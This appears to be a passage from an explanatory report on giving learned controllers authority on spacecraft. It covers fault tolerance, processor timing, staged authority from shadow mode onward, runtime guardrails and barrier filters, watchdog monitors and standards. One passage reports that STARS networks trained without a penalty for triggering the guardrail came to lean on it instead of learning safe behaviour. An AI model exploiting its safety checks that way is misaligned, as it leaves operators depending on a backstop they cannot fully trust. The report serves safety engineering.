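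Ma and Bloom injected all the faults in software and did not test the network in a particle beam. They assumed that the processor calculated correctly and that the scale factors for the weights were undamaged. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that a beam is more realistic, but injected faults let researchers follow an error through the network. The results for each level of damage are medians of 400 random fault patterns. A median is a fair measure of typical performance, but it could hide a rare pattern that makes a controller command full thrust.

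### Can a slow processor keep up?

A correct command can still cause harm if it arrives late. For the STARS programme, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) measured the computation time of a controller for a spacecraft that flies around another to inspect it. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, they timed a network with two layers of 256 nodes and several safety filters that alter dangerous commands. They estimated that the system would need to issue at most ten commands a second, so each calculation had to finish within 100 milliseconds.

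| Software | Typical time, radiation-tolerant processor | Longest time, radiation-tolerant processor | Longest time, three commercial boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Under 0.03 ms | 0.16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Network with the fastest filter | About 0.15 ms | 2 ms | 15 ms |
| Network with the slowest type of filter | 4 to 13 ms | 60 seconds, when the test stopped it | 1.9 seconds |

The radiation-tolerant processor looks faster partly because its programs were in C++, while the commercial boards used Python and a message-passing system. The network was never the bottleneck. The slowest filter searches step by step for a safe command, which occasionally takes a very long time. Its typical time would have easily met the requirement, but engineers have to design for the longest time. Even the fastest filter once took 148 milliseconds on a commercial board when the researchers gave it random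 commands without the network.

Dunlap and colleagues did not test a radiation-hardened processor, and the radiation-tolerant one they tested ran at up to 3.6 gigahertz. The processor on InnoCube, the small satellite that flew a learned attitude controller, took 38 milliseconds to run a network with about 11,000 weights. The STARS network has about 70,000 weights. If run time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the STARS network would take about 240 milliseconds on InnoCube and miss the deadline before any filter had run. At the same speed, ResNet-50, a common image network that needs roughly four billion multiplications per image, would take about four hours to process each one.

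### When sensors age and scenes change

A network can also become unreliable because its sensors degrade, even if every weight stays correct. Radiation creates bright false pixels in cameras and darkens some kinds of glass, and gyroscope errors change as parts wear. If a lens lets through 2% less light each year, images are almost 10% darker after five years. A checksum on the network would not detect this change in its input.

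SOHO's ageing solar panels lost about 22.5% of their output between December 1995 and February 2013. Much of the loss was gradual, but solar storms also caused sudden drops, which in one 18-month period totalled 5% of the original output. A fault detector trained on data from SOHO's first year would eventually classify healthy panels as faulty.

Software can detect a change in its input without knowing the right answers. Suppose the brightness of the training images averaged 100, with a standard deviation of 20 between images. The average of 400 similar, independent images should then have a standard deviation of 20/√400, or 1. If the latest 400 images average 90, the input has changed. But the satellite may just be passing over more ocean, which the network may handle well.

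Orbit-AWARE, the system that Geng and colleagues propose for satellites that choose which images to transmit, therefore separates three conditions:

- The input has changed.
- The input has changed and the network is behaving inconsistently, so its reliability is in doubt.
- Labelled images or other outside evidence confirm that the network is performing worse.

The satellite can detect the first two by monitoring the images, the network's scores and the mix of images waiting for transmission. A sudden rise in high scores might mean that a disaster is spreading, or that the network is scoring ordinary scenes too high. Images chosen without the network help show which is happening. Until the cause is clear, the satellite keeps more of those images and protects ones that conflict with the network's ranking. These steps are reversible, so a false alarm uses only some storage and transmission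 capacity.

Orbit-AWARE cannot confirm a loss of accuracy from input changes alone, so people on the ground usually have to label images first. An attitude controller is easier to check because an independent sensor can directly measure whether the satellite is pointing where it should.

### What remains untested for long missions

Commercial AI computers can spend a long time in orbit without being tested much. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an NVIDIA Jetson computer in low Earth orbit whose stored files showed no corruption after six months or a year. But its storage drive was on for only about 45 hours that year, or 0.5% of the time. The team saw no sign of radiation errors during experiments, but never deliberately checked whether the graphics processor calculated correctly.

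The flights of learned attitude controllers on InnoCube and the US CubeSat were too short to show the effect of years of radiation upsets. Engineers also cannot add up the results of separate tests of radiation, sensor drift and wear, because these problems can interact. For example, a worn reaction wheel may push the network into states it rarely visited before, where a damaged weight that had been harmless begins to affect control.

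Engineers could close part of this gap on the ground by placing a flight computer in a proton beam while it controls a simulated satellite with worn reaction wheels and drifting sensors. The beam could deliver years' worth of radiation particles in hours, and the simulator would show whether a silent error lasts long enough to turn the satellite away from the Sun.

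## How AI is given authority in flight

Ground tests cannot show how a learned component will behave after years of radiation and wear, so engineers also have to manage the risk in flight. They can start the component with no authority and increase it in steps, and use simpler software to block dangerous commands before they reach the spacecraft.

### From shadow mode to control

In shadow mode, a program controls nothing while engineers record what it would have done and compare that with what the operators or the existing software did. Next, it can recommend actions, which a person approves before the spacecraft carries them out. After that, it can act alone for a set time or within tight limits, with a fallback ready to take over. Operators then widen the limits as evidence builds up.

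| Step | What a mistake can do | What operators learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Waste some power and computing time | Whether the program works with real data on the real computer | Where a series of its own commands would lead |
| Advice | Cause harm if a person approves it | How often experts agree with the program | How it performs when nobody has time to check |
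| Limited control | Cause harm within the limits, or beyond them if the fallback fails | How the spacecraft responds to its commands | How it behaves outside the limits or over years |
| Wider control | Whatever the remaining safeguards allow | How it performs in normal service | How often it fails in rare situations |

In shadow mode, as in a test with recorded data, the new program never has to recover from its own mistakes. A long trial can therefore give good evidence about software connections but poor evidence about how well the program would control the spacecraft.

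An AI can only advise when a person has time to consider its recommendations, which rules out advice in the last metres of a docking. It also takes many recommendations to estimate how often an operator would disagree with the AI. If an operator agrees with 30 independent recommendations in a row, a true disagreement rate of almost 10% is still plausible at 95% confidence.

Operators can increase a program's authority one function at a time. For example, they could let it turn the solar panels towards the Sun without approval but require approval before it fires a thruster. They can also lower its authority by one level after retraining it.

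### A CubeSat agent with no command authority

*Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) divides the process of giving AI authority into six phases. Engineers train and test an agent in simulation, study its behaviour until operators can understand it, and check its connections on a ground model and then on the satellite. The agent then recommends actions, and finally acts alone, but only takes types of action that people have approved. The project carried out the first four phases with LIME, a 3U CubeSat owned by another organisation.

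The agent could take one of three actions: drift, which cancelled any queued tasks; turn the panels towards the Sun to charge the battery; or slow down the reaction wheels. In training, each run simulated six months of flight, and the reward depended on how long the satellite stayed operational. A run ended with a penalty if the battery went flat or the wheels reached their maximum speed.

The team tested the agent by varying the battery charge and wheel speed across their full ranges, keeping the other inputs normal, and plotting which action it chose. The agent chose almost at random, even in obvious cases such as a nearly empty battery, which it should have charged. The team then made survival harder by giving the simulated satellite a smaller battery and a lower limit on wheel speed. After retraining, the agent mostly chose to drift, whatever its readings were.

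The reward may explain this. If drifting usually keeps a simulated satellite alive, an agent rewarded only for survival gains little by doing anything else. Whitney and Melville plan to reward useful work as well.

The trial on the satellite exposed different problems. Some telemetry was in the wrong columns, so the agent received wheel speeds where it expected other measurements. Some units also differed from those in the simulation. Confusing revolutions per minute with radians per second, for example, changes a wheel speed almost tenfold. An agent with command authority would have acted on these inputs.

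Even recording the agent's choices was difficult. The first logs exceeded the satellite's data allowance, so the team sent down only the chosen actions. The team then could not reliably match those actions to the satellite's condition at the time, and had to restore the missing measurements once it received a larger allowance. A shadow trial needs enough radio capacity to send down the agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

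The agent had not passed the behaviour checks when it went to the satellite, and it was far from ready to give advice. Running it there was still reasonable because it could not send commands. The team found the column error at no risk to LIME and fixed it by labelling each measurement by name instead of position.

For later phases, operators need to know whether an agent does better than people. Whitney and Melville describe DORRE, a proposed mission that would give the same events to agents on eight CubeSats and to teams of students, then compare their cost, speed, quality and risk.

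### A network in control, with its safeguards in shadow mode

In the US CubeSat flight that AFRL announced in July 2026, a neural network controlled the satellite's orientation while the software meant to supervise it ran in shadow mode, the reverse of the usual arrangement. That software included a watchdog to look for signs that the network was entering unverified situations, and guardrails to intervene when the spacecraft approached a set limit.

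AFRL says it tested these systems "to ensure mission safety", but on this flight they could not intervene. The danger was limited because the test took place within one orbit and, if this was the flight that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a conventional system still turned the satellite.

A good reason to start safeguards in shadow mode is that a faulty safeguard can itself cause an accident, as when ispace's lander rejected correct altitude readings. A shadow trial lets engineers count false interventions before any of them affects the spacecraft. But the record becomes harder to interpret after the first intervention the safeguard would have made, because the network continues from a situation that an active safeguard might have prevented.

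In its announcement, AFRL did not report how often the guardrails would have intervened, and Hobbs and colleagues leave their results to a later paper. The flight is therefore evidence that a network can steer a satellite for part of an orbit after careful ground testing, but not yet that guardrails can protect the satellite from the network's mistakes.

### Switching and filtering

Guardrails are a form of runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks each command while the system runs. The guardrail reads the spacecraft's state and the controller's proposed command. If the command is safe, the guardrail passes it through unchanged; otherwise, it alters or replaces the command.

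The guardrail needs no information about how the controller works. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated this on a laboratory platform for testing spacecraft control, with a person at a joystick as the unverified controller. The guardrail kept the platform's line of sight out of a forbidden cone whatever the person commanded, according to the account of the STARS programme by Hobbs and colleagues.

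A switching guardrail has two possible outputs:

- the controller's command, if the predicted path stays within the safe limits
- a backup controller's command, if it does not

The backup may only end the danger, for example by backing the spacecraft away, or it may be an older controller that can continue the mission. Ordinary safe mode is a crude version of switching to a backup.

A filtering guardrail changes the command as little as it can. Engineers write each safety limit as a margin h(x), where x is the state of the spacecraft. The margin is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A command u is acceptable if

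ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. This is the control-barrier condition. It allows the margin to shrink quickly while it is large, but the allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and is zero once the margin reaches zero. A spacecraft that starts inside the limit and always meets the condition stays inside.

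The filter then searches for the command u that minimises

‖u_wanted − u‖²

while meeting this condition for every limit. If the controller's command already qualifies, the difference is zero and the filter leaves it alone.

Hobbs and colleagues describe switching as generally more conservative than filtering, since it replaces the whole command and usually handles only one or a few limits at a time. Filtering can handle many limits together, but it needs access to low-level commands such as thrust or torque. If a network only chooses pointing directions, its guardrail can change those directions or switch to a backup, but it cannot directly limit the torque that a separate system uses to follow them. This matters when different companies supply different layers of the software.

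### A braking limit worked through

A chaser approaching another spacecraft gives a simple example. Let its greatest deceleration be a = 0.01 metres per second squared. From a closing speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the highest safe speed at distance d is

v = √(2ad)

This is about 1.4 metres per second at 100 metres, 0.45 at 10 metres and 0.14 at one metre.

The safety margin is the distance left over after stopping:

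h = d − v²/2a

If the chaser brakes at a rate u, this margin changes at a rate of −v(1 − u/a). Putting that into the control-barrier condition, with α(h) equal to a constant k times h, gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

u ≥ a(1 − kh/v)

At 100 metres and one metre per second, the chaser needs 50 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 50 metres. With k = 0.01 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 0.005 metres per second squared, half the maximum. The filter would therefore raise a network command of 0.002 to 0.005, but pass a command of 0.008 unchanged.

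A simple switching guardrail would let the chaser continue at one metre per second for another 50 metres, then apply full braking. That leaves no margin if the thrusters respond late, so designers have to make it switch earlier. The filter starts braking sooner and brakes more gently. Both calculations leave out the sideways push from orbital motion, which a real guardrail has to account for.

### The limits used in STARS

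STARS, the US Air Force research programme, applied these methods to simulated spacecraft that inspect or dock with others. Hobbs and colleagues report that it handled 14 safety constraints, although their printed list contains 11:

- **Position:** avoid collisions, stay within a set distance of the target, and keep to paths that would not cause a collision if the thrusters failed.
- **Motion:** slow down when approaching, and respect limits on speed and on rotation rate.
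- **Pointing:** keep sensitive instruments away from the Sun, maintain contact with the ground, and generate enough power.
- **Resources:** keep temperatures acceptable and stay within a fuel limit.

The team derived its first requirements from a hazard analysis. It used filtering for most constraints but switching for fuel, because it could not write the limit on total fuel use as a barrier condition. One useful fallback for an inspecting spacecraft is an elliptical path around the target that requires no thrust.

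Limits can conflict. For example, the chaser might have to turn to brake when the only turn available in time would point a camera at the Sun. No command then satisfies every limit, so someone has to decide beforehand which limit can be broken. A prototype control screen for STARS lets an operator rank the limits, change their values or switch them off. The operator can also choose another trained network or send commands that override the network, and a timeline is meant to show when and why the guardrail intervened.

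These controls let operators direct a network whose inner workings they cannot read. But operators can also use them to switch off important limits as well as inconvenient ones. As of the 2025 account, the team had not yet studied whether the screen helps operators understand the system or judge when to trust it.

STARS researchers also found that networks trained with a guardrail, but no penalty for triggering it, came to rely on it in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely. Penalizing each intervention reduces the incentive to rely on the guardrail. In a separate simulation that Whitney and Melville cite, a learned policy for imaging satellites never triggered its guardrail, compared with an activation rate of 6.85% for a rule-based policy.

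Operators should therefore track how often the guardrail corrects the network's commands, as well as any accidents. A network that needs constant correction may have avoided accidents only because the guardrail has not failed yet.

### What the watchdog predicted

While a guardrail checks whether the spacecraft is approaching a known limit, a watchdog estimates whether the network is about to perform badly. The US CubeSat's watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that Hobbs and colleagues fitted to simulated flights. It uses activity inside the network to estimate the probability that the satellite will meet its requirements for following the target and avoiding the Sun. It also calculates how unusual each situation is compared with the simulations.

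With data from the flight, BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall clearly at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That is ample time for an onboard backup to take over, but too little for ground controllers unless they are already in contact and have a response ready. The score for unusual situations stayed low, so the watchdog was working in conditions like those it was trained on.

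The result is promising, but the failure was easy to foresee. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no direction can be both within the required 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. An orbital calculation can find such conflicts days ahead. A harder test would be a fault that can't be predicted from geometry, such as a sticking wheel or a corrupted model weight. The published result also covers only one scenario and gives no alarm threshold, so it does not show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms.

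The right response to the warning is also uncertain. The network missed the target because it was turning the sensor away from the Sun, which was safer. If the watchdog had switched control to a backup that could only follow the target, the satellite could have been in more danger. A prediction of poor performance can justify a switch only if the backup is likely to do better in the same situation.

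### When the guardrail is wrong

A guardrail is only as reliable as its data about the spacecraft. DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second when it hit its target. At that speed, a chaser with the braking power in the example above would have to begin stopping 112 metres away, but a guardrail using DART's faulty navigation data would not have intervened.

Engineers can allow for errors if they know how large these might be. Let e be the largest error in distance and s the largest error in speed. The chaser's measured speed must then stay below

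√(2a(d − e)) − s

At 10 metres, with a possible error of two metres in distance and five centimetres per second in speed, the limit falls from 0.45 to 0.35 metres per second. This protects against ordinary measurement errors but would not have helped DART, whose distance estimate was wrong by 130 metres. The guardrail needs its own sensor to catch an error that large.

The assumed strength of the thrusters can also be wrong. If a fault halves the deceleration, a chaser 10 metres from its target and moving at a supposedly safe 0.45 metres per second would still hit it at 0.32 metres per second. The STARS programme developed methods that tolerate certain faults and disturbances, but engineers have to state how large a disturbance the method must withstand.

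The 11 listed STARS constraints omit some dangers. For example, a chaser has to fire its thrusters towards the target to slow down, and the exhaust can push the target or coat its solar panels. Hazard analysis reduces such omissions, but engineers cannot check for a danger that nobody considered.

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a guardrail for small satellites that approves a command only if it satisfies six constraints, such as keeping the battery above 20% and the probability of a collision below 1 in 10,000. One advantage is that the checking time depends on the number of rules, not the size of the network. Each approved command also carries a score from 0 to 1, meant to help explain the decision. But the score may explain little, because the paper's formula gives exactly 1 to any command that passes every constraint. The system exists only in simulation,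 and its checks depend on an accurate model of the satellite's power, temperature and position.

A guardrail also cannot make a network do its job. LIME's agent mostly drifted, which would have broken no limit while the battery lasted. If a guardrail had then taken over to charge the battery, the satellite would have survived because of the guardrail, not the agent.

The fallback may be dangerous too, as Hitomi's safe mode was. Engineers therefore have to test it from the states in which it would take over, which are often worse than those in normal flight. InnoCube's Safety Cage could switch the wheels off, but a lander a kilometre above the ground needs a backup that can land it.

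### What the rules ask for

Petrucci (2025) writes in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* that there are no universally accepted standards for validating safety-critical AI in space. Existing rules still apply, including NASA's rules on safety-critical software, which can cover the guardrail as well as the network.

In Europe, the ECSS handbook ECSS-E-HB-40-02A gives guidance on developing, verifying and validating machine learning, while the requirements come from ECSS standards for software engineering and product assurance. Petrucci, who works for the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, argues that those standards suit traditional software better than neural networks. Independent reviewers normally examine requirements, design and code. For a neural network, they also need to examine the training data, the network's response to manipulated inputs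 and the effect of radiation on its weights.

He proposes different evidence for each of the three higher criticality categories:

| Category | Proposed evidence for a learned component |
|---|---|
| C | Basic testing, and documents that trace the software to its requirements |
| B | Checks that the data are sound and representative, plus independent verification of the model |
| A | Formal verification, redundancy, continuous monitoring and an analysis of what can be proved |

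This is one engineer's proposal, not an ECSS requirement. His summary of the categories also puts "mission-critical" failures in category A alongside threats to life, whereas ECSS classes the loss of an uncrewed mission as critical, which normally leads to category B. On his scale, a network that was the only means of pointing an uncrewed satellite might need a formal proof.

Such a proof is feasible only for small problems. Researchers at Stanford, working with STARS, analysed a network for docking in two dimensions and proved that the simulated chaser would eventually dock at a safe speed from anywhere within a bounded region. Hobbs and colleagues call this state of the art, but note that it depended on few inputs and simple dynamics.

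The ECSS rule on backups is a more practical route because it can require the most demanding proof for the guardrail instead of the network. Engineers can prove much more about a braking formula than about an image network, but they still have to show that no single failure in sensors, software or thrusters would make both the guardrail and the system it supervises fail.

Petrucci acknowledges several open problems with his method. Flight data may drift from the training data, rare cases may be missing, and formal proofs and detailed simulations require substantial resources. Approval on the ground therefore cannot be the last check, which is why his category A includes monitoring after deployment.

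### The dispute over caution

Hobbs and colleagues list uncertainty, opacity, inflexibility and brittleness in unfamiliar situations as barriers to trust within the space community. They add that many organisations will not launch experimental autonomous software because satellites cost so much. Science News' *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* argues more broadly that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown situations that exploration involves.

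Space Foundation's *What You Missed on The Vector Episode 24* (2025) summarises an interview in which a speaker from AIKO, which sells AI software, said that industry hesitancy and old infrastructure were slowing the adoption of AI. AIKO benefits if operators become less hesitant, but the complaint may still be correct.

In *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations* (August 2026 version), Halliwell argues for wider use of AI because no ground team can watch thousands of satellites in real time. He says that having people supervise fleets managed by AI is becoming the only workable arrangement. People would still set the rules and step in when something looked wrong. Halliwell was chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES and is now a partner at NewSpace Capital, a private equity firm that invests in space technology companies, so he too has an interest in the outcome.

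His argument supports automation more strongly than it supports learned components. He says that a medium-sized constellation can face dozens of collision warnings a day, too many for people to assess one by one. But if each warning took half an hour, three people working eight-hour shifts could assess 48 a day. At that rate, Starlink's roughly 800 avoidance manoeuvres a day would need about 50 people, even without counting warnings that led to no manoeuvre. Automation makes sense at that scale, but the method SpaceX describes doesn't need a neural network.

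Halliwell's case for AI in network management is better. Demand for broadband changes by the hour, satellites constantly move between ground stations, and a learned program may find better routes than fixed rules can. A poor choice slows some customers' connections until the next calculation. Operators can therefore give such a program wide authority early, but they learn little from this about whether to let one fire thrusters near a space station.

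Too much caution also limits what operators can learn, because a network kept in shadow mode never has to handle the consequences of its own commands. Hobbs and colleagues argue that working guardrails would allow tests near the limits of safe operation, where the most useful data lie, and would let a test continue after a correction instead of ending in safe mode. An operator could try this on a small satellite by having an active guardrail supervise a network and deliberately sending the guardrail unsafe commands. The result would do more to settle the dispute than another smooth manoeuvre, but the published results from flights so far include none of this kind.
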